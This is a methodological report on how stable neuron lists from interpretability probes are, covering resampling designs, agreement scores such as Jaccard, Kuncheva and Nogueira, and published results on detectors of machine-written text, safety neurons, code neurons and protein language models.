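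Seeds still need to be recorded carefully, because they also determine the resamples. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) derives the seed of every fold and bootstrap sample from one master number using fixed offsets, so anyone can recreate a particular run. Barnard also notes that parallel computation can introduce small numerical differences even when the seeds match.

### Documents, templates and preprocessing

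The overlap arithmetic assumes independent examples, as do Shah and Samworth's results. Tokens from one document are not independent, since they share a topic, an author and often the label. If a dataset has 500 documents of 40 tokens each and we split the tokens at random into two half-samples, practically every document will have tokens in both. The two neuron lists will therefore agree more than lists from new documents would.

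The solution is to resample whole documents, keeping all their tokens together. *penalizedclr* (2024), a software package for matched medical data, applies the same principle by drawing half of the matched pairs instead of half of the individual rows. Blicharz and Grunwald's data also come in pairs, because each human text is the source passage for a machine-written one. They say they balanced the labels in the folds, but don't say whether they kept the pairs together. If the two texts of a pair land in different half-samples, the halves overlap in topic even though no text appears in both.

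Prompts built from templates also need to be split by whole template, but there are often too few templates for this to work well. Six templates allow only ten splits into two groups of three. With so few, it is more informative to run the selector on each template separately and report where the selected neurons differ.

Every step that learns from the texts should also be repeated in each resample. For half-samples, *2D Stability Selection* (2026) requires that the selector use only its own half and that its settings be fixed beforehand or computed from that half. Rescaling the neurons is one such step, and Blicharz and Grunwald refit it on the training part of every fold. With thousands of texts, sharing one rescaling across runs would probably change little. A filter that uses the labels is riskier. Applying Gurnee and colleagues' mean-difference filter to all the texts before resampling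 gives every run the same shortlist, so the test misses any instability in the shortlist.

The stored activations are an exception. The model processes each text separately, so one can reuse them in every run.

### Reading a path over the penalty

A regularization path is the series of neuron lists that a selector returns as the penalty strength λ decreases. On fixed texts, it shows how much the list depends on λ. If a neuron enters under a strong penalty and stays as the penalty weakens, its selection does not depend on a particular λ. An L1-penalized probe can also drop a neuron it selected earlier, typically because neurons that jointly carry the same information have entered, so it is worth checking whether other neurons have replaced one that enters and later leaves.

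The usual overlap scores work poorly here because the lists differ in length. Even if a 283-neuron list from Blicharz and Grunwald's sweep contained every neuron of an 18-neuron one, the shared neurons would make up only 6% of the two lists combined. A better measure is the share of the shorter list that also appears in the longer one.

One can also repeat the whole path in every half-sample, but halving the number of texts at the same C doubles the relative weight of the penalty, because scikit-learn sums the prediction errors over the texts. In the published sweep on texts by GPT-4, C = 0.005 selected an average of 80 neurons from 7,500 texts but only 51 from 3,500. With C = 0.01, the smaller samples gave 78. For the other five generators, doubling C also brought the average to within seven neurons of the larger sample's. Keeping C times the number of texts constant therefore makes half-samples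 comparable with the full run.

Another option is to fix the length of the list. *View selection in multi-view stacking* (2020) lowers the penalty in each half-sample until the selector has picked a preset number of variables. This suits someone who wants to publish "the top 20 neurons", since it tests whether the same neurons make the top 20 each time.

A path also makes it easy to pick a λ that makes the selection look more stable than it is. Very strong penalties select nothing, and two empty lists are identical. At C = 0.001 with 2,000 texts or fewer, Blicharz and Grunwald's selector returned no neurons for any generator, and they scored these settings 1.0 but marked them as degenerate. To avoid this, they required at least 50 neurons and then chose the setting with the best agreement for the worst generator. At 7,500 texts, the strongest eligible penalty won by a clear margin, so choosing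 it this way probably inflated the reported agreement very little. But that agreement is specific to lists of the length this penalty produces. For GPT-4, agreement fell from 0.75 at the chosen setting to 0.54 at C = 0.05.

Other rules for choosing λ carry similar risks. *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) looks for a penalty that gives high stability with the least loss of accuracy. This is a sensible way to choose λ, but the final stability figure should then come from texts not used to choose it. *penalizedclr* reports each variable's highest selection frequency over all the penalties tried, so adding penalties to the grid can raise these frequencies but never lower them. The simplest protection is to fix the grid and the main λ before looking at any overlap, and to publish agreement and list length for every penalty in the grid.

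### A minimal design

A modest test along these lines needs about 600 fits per dataset:

1. Fix the definition of a neuron, the selector, the unit of resampling and a grid of about six penalties. Mark one penalty as the main one.
2. Run the selector on all the texts. This gives the list that one would publish.
3. Repeat that run with five solver seeds. If the lists differ, fix the optimization before going on.
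4. Split the documents at random into two halves, 50 times, and run the whole grid on each half. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for analyzing DNA and RNA sequences, uses the same 50 pairs.
5. Repeat step 4 on a second dataset for the concept, if there is one, with the same number of texts per half.

The 100 half-samples estimate an inclusion frequency near 50% with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with 13 points for 15 runs. More runs would reduce this error but would not make up for a small dataset, because they all draw on the same texts. Each half also has to be large enough for the selector to return a list. A few runs on quarters of the data help show whether agreement is still rising with sample size. If lists from halves agree much better than lists from quarters, the full dataset probably gives a more stable list than the halves do.

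Fitting the probes takes little compute once the activations are stored. Blicharz and Grunwald's sweep of 3,240 fits took about an hour on a laptop, though a probe over hundreds of thousands of MLP units would take longer.

The record of each run should include the seed, the document identifiers, the penalty, the solver's convergence status, the rescaling values, the accuracy on texts outside the run and the weight of every neuron, including the zeros. For 9,216 neurons, the weights from 600 fits take up about 22 megabytes. A list of only the selected neurons would be smaller, but it would not show whether a neuron missing from a run had been replaced by one of its near-copies.

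## Scoring how much two neuron lists agree

A stability test produces many neuron lists, and the usual way to compare two of them is Jaccard similarity: the number of neurons they share divided by the number that appear in either. If both lists have *k* neurons and share *r*, this is

J = r / (2k − r)

Jaccard similarity is 1 for identical lists and 0 for disjoint ones. Values in between are easy to misread, because each replacement adds a neuron to the bottom of the fraction as well as removing one from the top. The shared fraction is easier to interpret:

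r / k = 2J / (1 + J)

For lists of different lengths, the right-hand side gives the shared neurons divided by the average length.

In Blicharz and Grunwald's BERT study, the probe selected about 74 of 9,216 neurons per run for texts by GPT-4, with a mean Jaccard of 0.763 between runs. The shared fraction is 0.87, so two runs typically share about 64 neurons. In another setting, with only 1,000 texts, the lists had 29 neurons and a mean Jaccard of 0.356. The shared fraction is then 0.53, or about 15 neurons.

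### Correcting for chance

Two lists can also share neurons by luck. Suppose we draw both at random from *d* neurons. Each neuron on the second list has a probability of k/d of being on the first, and there are *k* of them, so the expected overlap is

k × k/d = k²/d

Two random lists of k neurons, each drawn from the same d neurons, share k²/d neurons on average. For 74 of 9,216 neurons, this is 0.6, and more than half of random pairs share none. For 100 of 768, it is 13. A given neuron is on all of three random lists with probability (k/d)³, so three lists have k³/d² neurons in common on average, or about 1.7 for 100 of 768. Antverg and Belinkov use 13 and 1.7 as their baselines. In multilingual BERT, they found that the top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and in French had 70 in common, far more than the 13 expected by chance.

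Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, builds the chance level into the score:

(r − k²/d) / (k − k²/d)

This score divides the overlap beyond chance by the largest possible overlap beyond chance. It is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. In the example, the score is (64 − 0.6) / (74 − 0.6) = 0.86, almost the same as the shared fraction, because the overlap expected by chance is only 0.6 neurons. The correction matters more when a list covers much of the layer. Sharing 70 of 100 neurons out of 768 gives 0.66 instead of 0.70, and sharing two of three features out of ten gives 0.52 instead of 0.67.

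Kuncheva's index requires lists of equal length, which an L1-penalized probe rarely returns. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, remove this restriction and score any number of lists at once. For *M* runs, let p_f be the inclusion frequency of neuron *f* and k̄ the average list length. Their score is

Φ = 1 − Σ_f s_f² / (k̄(1 − k̄/d)), where s_f² = p_f(1 − p_f) × M/(M − 1)

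The sum measures how much selection varies from run to run, and the denominator is the value expected from random lists. Nogueira and colleagues also prove that the average overlap between two runs equals k̄ − Σ_f s_f². Substituting this into the score gives

Φ = (average overlap − k̄²/d) / (k̄ − k̄²/d)

which is Kuncheva's formula with averages in place of *r* and *k*. When all lists have the same length, the two scores are identical.

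A score should meet five requirements: work for lists of any length, fall as selection becomes more variable, stay within fixed bounds, reach its maximum only when all lists are identical, and average 0 for random lists. None of the 15 existing scores compared met all five. Jaccard fails only the requirement to average 0 for random lists, and Kuncheva's index fails only the requirement to work for lists of any length.

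| Score | 74 neurons per list | 29 neurons per list | Allows different lengths | Corrects for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.763 | 0.356 | Yes | No |
| Shared fraction | 0.87 | 0.53 | Yes | No |
| Kuncheva | 0.86 | 0.52 | No | Yes |
| Nogueira and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| Jaccard divided by its chance value | 189 | 226 | Yes | Misleadingly |

The best choice for a report is the score of Nogueira and colleagues, together with the average list length and the average number of shared neurons. Jaccard is worth adding because most published results use it. All of these scores count a swap between two neurons that are near-copies of each other as a full disagreement. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem with a separate measure.

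### How precise the score is

A score from 15 runs is an estimate, and Nogueira and colleagues derive a confidence interval for it. When all lists have the same length, their standard error reduces to

2 × SD(a) / (√M × k(1 − k/d))

A run's *a* is the sum of the inclusion frequencies of the neurons it selected. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If *a* had a standard deviation of 1.5 neurons over 15 runs of the example, the interval would be 0.86 ± 0.02. The 105 pairs among 15 runs are not independent measurements, because each run appears in 14 of them.

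The formula assumes independent runs. In simulations with 100 such runs, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time. Resamples of a single dataset are independent only if we take the dataset as given, so the interval doesn't include how much the score would vary between datasets. Complementary half-samples aren't independent even if we take the dataset as given. For 50 such splits, a simpler method is to score the two halves of each split against each other and divide the standard deviation of the 50 scores by √50 to get the standard error of their mean.

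Nogueira and colleagues also use a verbal scale from research on agreement between human raters, where scores above 0.75 are excellent and those below 0.40 are poor. On this scale, the 29-neuron list counts as "intermediate to good", although half of its neurons change from run to run. The number of neurons that change is more informative than the label.

### Scores that look better than they should

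The Jaccard index of two empty lists is 0/0, which Blicharz and Grunwald set to 1. This convention can raise the mean even when some lists aren't empty. For GPT-4 with 3,500 texts and their strongest penalty, they report a mean Jaccard of 0.867 and an average list length that rounds to 0. If 14 of the 15 lists were empty and one was not, 91 of the 105 pairs would score 1 and the rest 0, giving the same mean of 0.867. The score of Nogueira and colleagues would be about 0 for these lists. It is undefined when every list is empty, a case they exclude by assuming that a selector always returns something. Kuncheva suggests a value of 0 in this case. Whatever the convention, a report should give the number of runs that returned an empty list.

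**List length.** The chance value of Jaccard is k/(2d − k), which rises from 0.004 for 74 of 9,216 neurons to 0.07 for 100 of 768 and to 1/3 for half of all neurons. Correcting for chance removes this effect but doesn't make long and short lists comparable. In the GPT-4 sweep, lengthening the lists from 80 to 283 neurons lowers the chance-corrected score from 0.86 to 0.69, because longer lists include more neurons that barely qualify. A comparison between two selectors should therefore use lists of about the same length.

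**Multiples of chance.** Blicharz and Grunwald report that the agreement between their neuron lists is 150 to 230 times the chance value. This rules out random selection, but it is a poor measure of stability. For lists of 74 neurons, a Jaccard of 0.6 is about 150 times the chance value, even though a quarter of the list changes between runs. Two lists of ten neurons that share only two have about 205 times the chance value. The multiple can also rank results in the wrong order. Among the six text generators, Mistral has the second-lowest Jaccard but the highest multiple, because its lists are the shortest and so have the smallest chance value.

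**Comparison with the full-data list.** *RACE* (2026) compares lists from subsets of a programming benchmark with the list from all 378 problems. With 100 problems, the top 1% of MLP neurons in a small Qwen model had a Jaccard similarity of 0.82 with the full-data list, so about 90% of them matched. But the full set contains those 100 problems, and agreement has to reach 1 once the subset contains all 378. Lists from two separate sets of 100 problems would probably agree less.

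### Harder baselines than random lists

Real selectors never choose uniformly among all neurons, so their lists easily agree more than random lists do. Shuffling the labels once, before any resampling, and repeating the whole test gives a more demanding baseline. Because the shuffled labels are meaningless, any remaining agreement comes from the shared texts or from the selector's general preference for certain neurons. If human and machine-written texts come in pairs, the labels should be swapped at random within pairs. Fixing the list length also helps, because an L1 probe may select no neurons when trained on shuffled labels at the original penalty.

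This baseline can be much higher than k²/d. Suppose a mean-difference ranking selects 74 of 9,216 rescaled neurons using shuffled labels. By the same kind of normal approximation as in the earlier examples, the expected overlap is:

| Two runs on | Shared neurons out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Two training sets from one 5-fold split | about 20 |
| Two independent half-samples | about 7 |
| Two complementary half-samples | about 0.6 |

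Cross-validation can therefore reproduce about a quarter of a list that is pure noise. The 64 shared neurons in the example are well above 20, so the list isn't just noise. Blicharz and Grunwald used an L1 probe, for which the figure would differ, but 20 is still a much fairer comparison than 0.6.

Antverg and Belinkov use random labels in a similar way to check a probe's accuracy. They assign a random label to each distinct word, measure how accurately the probe learns these labels, and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real task. A probe that does well on both the real and random labels may be memorizing words.

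Another baseline uses random lists matched to the real ones by layer and variance. They are built by sorting the neurons in each layer into, say, ten groups by variance and replacing each selected neuron with a random one from its group. Matching on variance matters most when neurons are ranked by the mean difference in their raw activations, because that ranking favors neurons with large values.

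Matching by layer can change a result considerably. Blicharz and Grunwald found 62 stable neurons for Cohere and 45 for Mistral. The two lists share 21 neurons, which they report as 86 times chance. But 19 of the Cohere neurons and 16 of the Mistral neurons are in BERT's last layer. Random lists with the same numbers in the last two layers, and the rest spread evenly over the first ten, would share 0.54 neurons on average, compared with 0.30 if layers were ignored. Accounting for layers therefore cuts the multiple almost in half, to about 48, though an overlap of 21 neurons is still impressive.

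Random sets of the same size are also useful for judging accuracy. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) used them to predict hallucination in four language models, most of them medical. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was between 0.76 and 0.86, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Randomly chosen neurons can therefore predict hallucination fairly well.

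### What a histogram adds

A mean score can't show whether it is always the same neurons that change. The table gives three ways that lists of 74 neurons could share about 64 on average, and what we would expect to see in 15 runs for each.

| How each run fills its list | Neurons in at least 12 runs | Neurons selected at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 74 drawn from the same 86 | 73 | 86 |
| 59 fixed, 15 drawn from the same 45 others | 59 | 104 |
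| 64 fixed, 10 drawn from all other neurons | 64 | 213 |
| Published result for GPT-4 | 60 | 106 |

The published counts closely match the second row, where a nearly fixed core of neurons recurs and the rest change between runs. An average run selects at least 14 neurons outside the 60 stable ones, so about a fifth of a typical list would be neurons that fall below the study's 80% threshold. The mean Jaccard of 0.763 alone would not distinguish this pattern from the first row, which has no core.

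Méloux and colleagues report the variance of the pairwise Jaccard values as well as the mean. The variance helps spot runs that fall into separate clusters, with high overlap within each cluster and little between them. It wouldn't help much here, because the standard deviation would be about 0.02 in the first row and 0.03 in the second.

A histogram of inclusion frequencies distinguishes a stable core from an unstable edge. The horizontal axis is the share of runs that select a neuron, and the height of each bar is the number of neurons with that share. The bar at zero is best left out, since it would contain 9,110 neurons in the example and make the other bars too short to read. A core appears as a tall bar near 100%, and an unstable edge appears as a spread of neurons below it. Neurons near 50% lower the score the most. With many runs, a neuron at 50% lowers the average overlap by 0.25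 neurons, compared with 0.09 for a neuron at 90%.

Nogueira and colleagues ran an elastic net on 100 bootstrap samples of synthetic data with 100 features, of which 50 were relevant and strongly correlated. Feature selection had a stability of 0.34 under the penalty with the best fit and 0.98 under a stronger penalty, although both misclassified 14% of examples. The stronger penalty selected all 50 relevant features in every run and rarely selected an irrelevant one. Real activations are unlikely to divide so neatly into relevant and irrelevant features, but the example shows that accuracy alone may give no reason to prefer the more stable setting.

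### When to compare rankings

Some selectors rank every neuron, and the published list is cut off at an arbitrary length. Two runs can then produce nearly the same ranking but different lists if many neurons are close to the cut-off. One can instead compare the rankings directly with Spearman's rho, the correlation between the neurons' ranks in the two runs. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho*, prove that rho is the natural measure of stability when the final ranking comes from averaging ranks over runs.

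Spearman's rho suits someone who will use the whole ranking, for example to decide how many neurons to remove. It measures the stability of a short list poorly because a shift of ten places counts the same at the top of the ranking as at the bottom. If the top 74 of 9,216 neurons swapped places with the next 74 and nothing else changed, the published list would be entirely different, but rho would still be above 0.9999. Rho also works poorly for L1 weights, since thousands of neurons are tied at zero.

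Some rank-based scores reduce this problem by giving more weight to disagreements near the top. A simpler option is to plot Kuncheva's index at every list length, as Kuncheva did for greedy selection on a spam-filtering dataset with 57 features. When the accuracy estimates were precise enough, all ten runs chose the frequency of the dollar sign first, and agreement dropped immediately after that first feature. For a neuron ranking, such a plot could show that the first 20 neurons are reliable even if the first 100 are not.

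## What has been measured on language models

Blicharz and Grunwald tested six penalties and six sample sizes for each of six text generators. For each combination, they drew 15 samples of texts, ran the L1 probe on BERT's 9,216 hidden-state coordinates and averaged the Jaccard similarity over all pairs of lists of selected neurons. The table shows the results for GPT-4, whose texts are the easiest to tell from human writing (98.8% accuracy with all the neurons), and Cohere, whose texts are the hardest (90.5%). The average list length is in brackets.

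| Texts | GPT-4, C = 0.005 | Cohere, C = 0.005 | GPT-4, C = 0.05 | Cohere, C = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | no neurons | no neurons | 0.205 (57) | 0.101 (61) |
| 1,000 | 0.433 (9) | 0.137 (2) | 0.282 (88) | 0.127 (122) |
| 2,000 | 0.510 (29) | 0.469 (21) | 0.310 (134) | 0.165 (226) |
| 3,500 | 0.617 (51) | 0.553 (42) | 0.353 (184) | 0.217 (352) |
| 5,000 | 0.684 (65) | 0.612 (57) | 0.414 (232) | 0.285 (472) |
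| 7,500 | 0.751 (80) | 0.715 (88) | 0.535 (283) | 0.443 (642) |

Agreement between lists rises with the number of texts and falls as the penalty weakens. In the worst setting, two Cohere lists of about 61 neurons each have about 11 in common. At the setting used for the main results (7,500 texts and C = 0.005), two GPT-4 lists of 80 neurons each have about 69 in common.

Each column mixes two effects because adding texts at a fixed C also makes the lists longer. Four settings in the grid avoid this by keeping C times the number of texts at 10. In those settings, every generator's lists average between 19 and 30 neurons.

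| Generator | 500 texts | 1,000 texts | 2,000 texts | 5,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.254 | 0.356 | 0.510 | 0.692 |
| GPT-2 | 0.202 | 0.308 | 0.464 | 0.744 |
| MPT | 0.281 | 0.437 | 0.619 | 0.774 |
| Mistral | 0.322 | 0.461 | 0.552 | 0.731 |
| LLaMA | 0.280 | 0.444 | 0.559 | 0.782 |
| Cohere | 0.191 | 0.309 | 0.469 | 0.708 |

Two lists share about 40% of their neurons at 500 texts and 85% at 5,000, averaged over the generators. Much of the disagreement between lists from small samples is therefore sampling noise.

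### How much of the agreement comes from shared texts

The larger samples probably agree partly because they contain many of the same texts. An appendix to the paper mentions 9,996 stored texts, apparently for each generator. If the samples were random draws from this pool, the overlap would be about 20% at 2,000 texts, 50% at 5,000 and 75% at 7,500. The paper doesn't report these overlaps, so they are this report's inferences, as is the correction that follows.

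Suppose that two runs on *n* texts each share a fraction *f* of them. The noise in the difference between their scores is then proportional to

√((1 − f) / n)

If neurons are spread fairly evenly around the cut-off, the number that change between runs should also be proportional to this quantity. Going from 2,000 texts with a 20% overlap to 5,000 with a 50% overlap halves it. The measured share of the list that differs between two runs also falls by about half, from 31% to 15%, averaged over the six generators. If the runs shared no texts, the formula would predict a fall to only about 20%.

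The correction is larger at 7,500 texts. With C = 0.005, about 16% of the list differs between runs (average Jaccard 0.72). These runs share 75% of their texts, so the formula implies that two entirely separate datasets of this size would differ in about a third of the list (Jaccard about 0.5). This estimate is rough because it ignores competition between correlated neurons.

The study's best-known figures, Jaccard values of 0.67 to 0.76 across folds and seeds, need nearly the same correction. Each run used 6,000 training texts, and two runs shared about 79% of their texts on average. Blicharz and Grunwald could check the estimate with the activations they already have by splitting the pool into two separate sets of about 5,000 texts.

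The main runs also show that accuracy is a poor guide to stability. Cohere's probe is by far the least accurate and LLaMA's is 98.6% accurate, but Cohere's lists agree with each other about as well as LLaMA's do (0.749 for Cohere and 0.756 for LLaMA). GPT-2 has the least stable lists, although its probe is 95.9% accurate. Its 15 runs selected 146 different neurons in total, but only 60 of them appeared in 12 or more runs. An average GPT-2 list has 85 neurons, so at least 29% of them appeared in fewer than 12 runs. For Cohere, the figure is at least 14%.

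### The same label on different texts

All six probes have the same nominal task, telling machine-written text from human text. But Blicharz and Grunwald found little overlap between the stable sets (neurons selected in at least 12 of 15 runs) for different generators. The overlap depended on whether the generators were base models, which have learned only to continue text, or instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests.

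| Pair of generators | Number of pairs | Average Jaccard | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both instruction-tuned | 6 | 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.24 |
| Both base models | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| One of each | 8 | 0.015 | 0 to 0.05 |

Three of the mixed pairs have no neurons in common. The overlap within each group is clearly above the chance level of about 0.003, but much lower than the roughly 0.5 estimated above for two fresh datasets from one generator. Sampling noise alone is therefore very unlikely to explain the differences between generators. The probes seem to pick up traits of particular generators, or of the two kinds of model, more than a general property of machine-written text. The split between the two kinds is based on only two base models, GPT-2 and MPT, so it might not hold for others.

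A list of neurons selected on some generators can still be useful for others. Blicharz and Grunwald also sorted 11 generators into five families, selected neurons using four families and tested the resulting probe on the fifth.

| Family left out | Neurons selected | Accuracy with these neurons | Accuracy with all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 119 | 76.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT | 91 | 88.8% | 98.2% |
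| LLaMA | 125 | 93.7% | 99.7% |
| Mistral | 106 | 85.6% | 96.6% |
| MPT | 110 | 85.7% | 99.1% |

A detector may keep much of its accuracy on an unfamiliar generator even though rerunning the selection on that generator would pick a different list of neurons. This test doesn't show that neurons selected from base models alone would work on instruction-tuned ones, because the training data always mixed the two.

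Antverg and Belinkov's Spanish and French lists for grammatical number shared 70 of 100 neurons, so lists from different sources of text can agree well. Spanish and French mark number in similar ways, and the model learned both languages together. The lists from text generators had no such advantage. We can't infer from a shared label alone how much two lists will overlap.

### Changing the seed or the prompts

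In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for "safety neurons", whose activation indicates that a request is harmful. They then retrained only these neurons to make models refuse such requests more reliably. They measured the stability of their lists of safety neurons in ten chat models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Behrouzi and colleagues count two neurons for each MLP unit, which differs from the definition given earlier. Each MLP in these models computes two vectors, applies a nonlinear function to one of them, and then multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate. The researchers probe both vectors before the multiplication. For each prompt, they record each neuron's highest value over all tokens. They train a linear probe for each layer to separate harmful from benign prompts, then select neurons with a positive weight more than three standard deviations above the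 layer's average.

One test changed only the random seed for training the probe. The other replaced one set of harmful prompts with another and kept the benign prompts. The table gives the Jaccard similarity for each test.

| Model | New seed | New harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.905 | 0.908 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.876 | 0.949 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.633 | 0.839 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.674 | 0.933 |
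| Phi-4-mini | 0.735 | 0.893 |
| Phi-4 | 0.684 | 0.917 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.789 | 0.887 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.859 | 0.843 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.694 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.831 | 0.915 |
| Average | 0.768 | 0.902 |

The seed test uses the same texts for every run. Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the differences between the neuron lists to randomness in training the probe, which could mean its starting weights, the order of the training examples or both. A penalized probe with a unique solution should return the same list for every seed once training has converged. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, two lists share only about 78% of their neurons, so the rest of each list depends on how the optimization ran.

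Behrouzi and colleagues suggest that the neurons whose selection changes are mostly redundant or close to the threshold. That is plausible, but pairwise Jaccard values can't confirm it. Confirming it would require inclusion frequencies over many seeds and each neuron's average distance from the threshold. The selection may also change because the probes stopped training too early or had no single best solution. Either problem would be easier to fix than redundancy in the model.

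Surprisingly, for nine of the ten models, new harmful prompts change the list less than a new seed does. This is probably because the comparison between prompt sets kept the rest of the probing setup fixed, presumably including the seed, which would give both runs the same starting weights and training order. Repeating the procedure with both new prompts and a new seed should therefore give agreement closer to the values in the seed column, or lower.

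Behrouzi and colleagues interpret the high overlap between prompt sets as evidence that the neurons respond to harmfulness in general. But both runs compared the harmful prompts with the same benign prompts, questions from a reasoning dataset. A neuron that responds to any request unlike a reasoning question could score highly in both runs. Changing the benign prompts too, for example to harmless requests worded like the harmful ones, would be a much better test.

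An unstable list may still be good enough for retraining. The researchers tried selection thresholds of two, three and four standard deviations. If the weights followed a normal distribution, the lowest threshold would select about 17 times as many neurons as the middle one. After retraining, the average success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) fell from 44.5% to 0.5% at the lowest threshold, 1.1% at the middle one and 3.7% at the highest. Retraining evidently does not require one exact list of safety neurons, so its success does not show that the selected neurons are the only ones suited to it.

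### Scoring more examples

*RACE* scores neurons without using labels or training a probe. For each token, it measures how much a neuron contributes to its module's output, in the direction of that output. The neuron's score is its average contribution minus a margin for uncertainty, so neurons that contribute consistently score higher than those that contribute strongly on only a few tokens.

The full ranking described earlier comes from only 378 programming problems. *RACE* scores every token the model generates in its answers, which gives 98,560 observations, or about 261 per problem.

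The margin of uncertainty is calculated as if all these observations were independent, but tokens from the same answer are not. If a neuron contributed equally to every token of an answer, there would be only 378 independent observations, and the margin would be about 16 times too small. The tokens are probably less dependent than that, but a small margin still doesn't establish that 378 new problems would produce the same ranking.

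The robustness check on *RACE*'s statistical settings also provides almost no evidence about the effect of new problems. Changing the prior, which encodes assumptions made before seeing the data, left the top 1% of neurons almost the same, with a Jaccard index of at least 0.98. We would expect this with so many observations, since the data then outweigh the prior.

The choice of tokens matters much more. When *RACE* used only the first generated token of each answer, switching off the top 1% of MLP neurons in each layer lowered accuracy on the programming problems from 82.3% to 70.4%. When it used all tokens, switching off the same number of neurons lowered accuracy to 3.2%. The paper doesn't report how much the two lists of neurons overlap, but their effects differ too much for the lists to be interchangeable. One cause may be the smaller number of observations, which is the paper's explanation.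 Another may be that the first token is often a standard opening with little relation to the code.

*RACE* also compares the lists of neurons for code, mathematics and general text from Wikipedia. It measures overlap as the number of neurons on all three lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Share of neurons selected in each layer | MLP neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.085 | 0.264 |
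| Top 5% | 0.110 | 0.249 |
| Top 10% | 0.137 | 0.258 |

Three random lists would score below 0.005 even if each contained 10% of the neurons. The attention neurons here are single coordinates of the attention output, not whole attention heads. Many more of them recur across the three domains.

In this case, repeated selection may indicate that a neuron is not dedicated to the concept. The researchers switched off the five MLP neurons ranked highest in each layer on the unfiltered code list. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 264% on programming problems and 741% on Wikipedia text. They then removed neurons that also ranked high for Wikipedia text and switched off the top 1% of the rest, or about 97 neurons per layer. This raised perplexity by 77% on programming problems and only 3% on Wikipedia text. At least some of the highest-ranked "code neurons"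 were therefore important to the model in general. A test that only resampled programming problems could select such neurons every time without showing that they also matter for other text.

### Attention heads and MLP neurons

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether larger components are easier to find again. It studies protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. The models had to fill in a hidden amino acid in a segment that appears twice in a protein, sometimes with small differences between the copies.

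Their selector uses attribution, not probing. It estimates how much the model's prediction would change if a component's activation were replaced with its activation on an altered version of the protein. We can't infer a probe's stability from the stability of such a selector, although both depend on a sample of examples and a cut-off.

The researchers repeated the search five times with different subsets of proteins, and then analyzed only the components that the runs selected consistently.

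| Model | Attention heads selected consistently | MLP neurons selected consistently |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-3 | 149 of 1,152 (13%) | 3,394 (1.7% of all neurons) |
| ESM-C | 102 of 648 (16%) | 3,510 (3.2% of all neurons) |

These percentages compare the recurring components with the whole model, not with the list from one run, so they don't measure stability. The paper's other figures allow a rough estimate of stability for ESM-3. About 3% of the neurons in each layer, or about 5,900 in total, were enough to recover most of the circuit's performance. If each run selected that many, the 3,394 consistent neurons would be about 58% of a typical list.

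The estimate is much higher for attention heads, at roughly nine in ten. The circuit contains about 17% of the model's heads and MLP blocks, including most of the MLP blocks. This leaves around 160 heads, of which 149 are consistent.

The gap could arise because an attention head contains many coordinates. If importance shifts from one coordinate to a near-copy in the same head, the list of heads stays the same, but a list of individual neurons would change. There are also far more neurons than heads, so more of them are likely to be close to the cut-off. Whatever the cause, a stable list of heads does not guarantee a stable list of neurons from the same model.

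Pomerants and colleagues studied only consistent components because earlier work had found that circuits vary a lot between runs. This makes their descriptions of individual neurons more credible, but their analysis provides little information about the neurons that changed between runs, some of which may have the same function as the ones that recurred.

### Changing the selector

Blicharz and Grunwald compared their L1 probe with a method that ranks neurons individually by AUROC and keeps every neuron above 0.7 or below 0.3 that also passes a significance test. They conclude from the low Jaccard values mentioned earlier (0.05 to 0.19) that the two methods select largely different neurons. However, converting these values into numbers of shared neurons leads to a different conclusion for most generators. The conversion is approximate because it uses average list lengths.

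| Generator | L1 list | AUROC list | Shared neurons | Share of the shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74 | 491 | 64 | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 85 | 86 | 15 | 18% |
| MPT | 61 | 784 | 43 | 71% |
| Mistral | 58 | 238 | 38 | 66% |
| LLaMA | 64 | 308 | 45 | 71% |
| Cohere | 72 | 38 | 17 | 45% |

For GPT-4, the AUROC list contains most of the L1 list, although by chance the two would share only about four neurons. MPT, Mistral and LLaMA show the same pattern, as we would expect if the L1 probe keeps a few neurons from large correlated groups.

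For GPT-2, by contrast, most of the neurons that the L1 probe selects fail the AUROC test, presumably because they are useful mainly in combination with others. The two methods therefore produce different lists, and it would be hard to defend either one as "the GPT-2 detection neurons".

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) proposed judging neuron-selection methods by how well they agree with one another, because there is no ground truth to show which method's list of neurons is correct. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, they compare a large set of methods on 20 concepts and three pretrained models. They argue that we can be more confident in a method if its results are compatible with those of most other methods.

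If very different selectors pick the same neuron, that is useful evidence that the choice doesn't just reflect one method's peculiarities. Agreement is weaker evidence about which selector is best. If most of the methods compared score neurons individually, they will tend to agree with each other, and an L1 probe will look bad for leaving out near-copies of the neurons it selects, even when it does so by design. The comparison is most informative if it includes several methods that score neurons individually and several that select them jointly, and uses lists of equal length.

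### Changing the model

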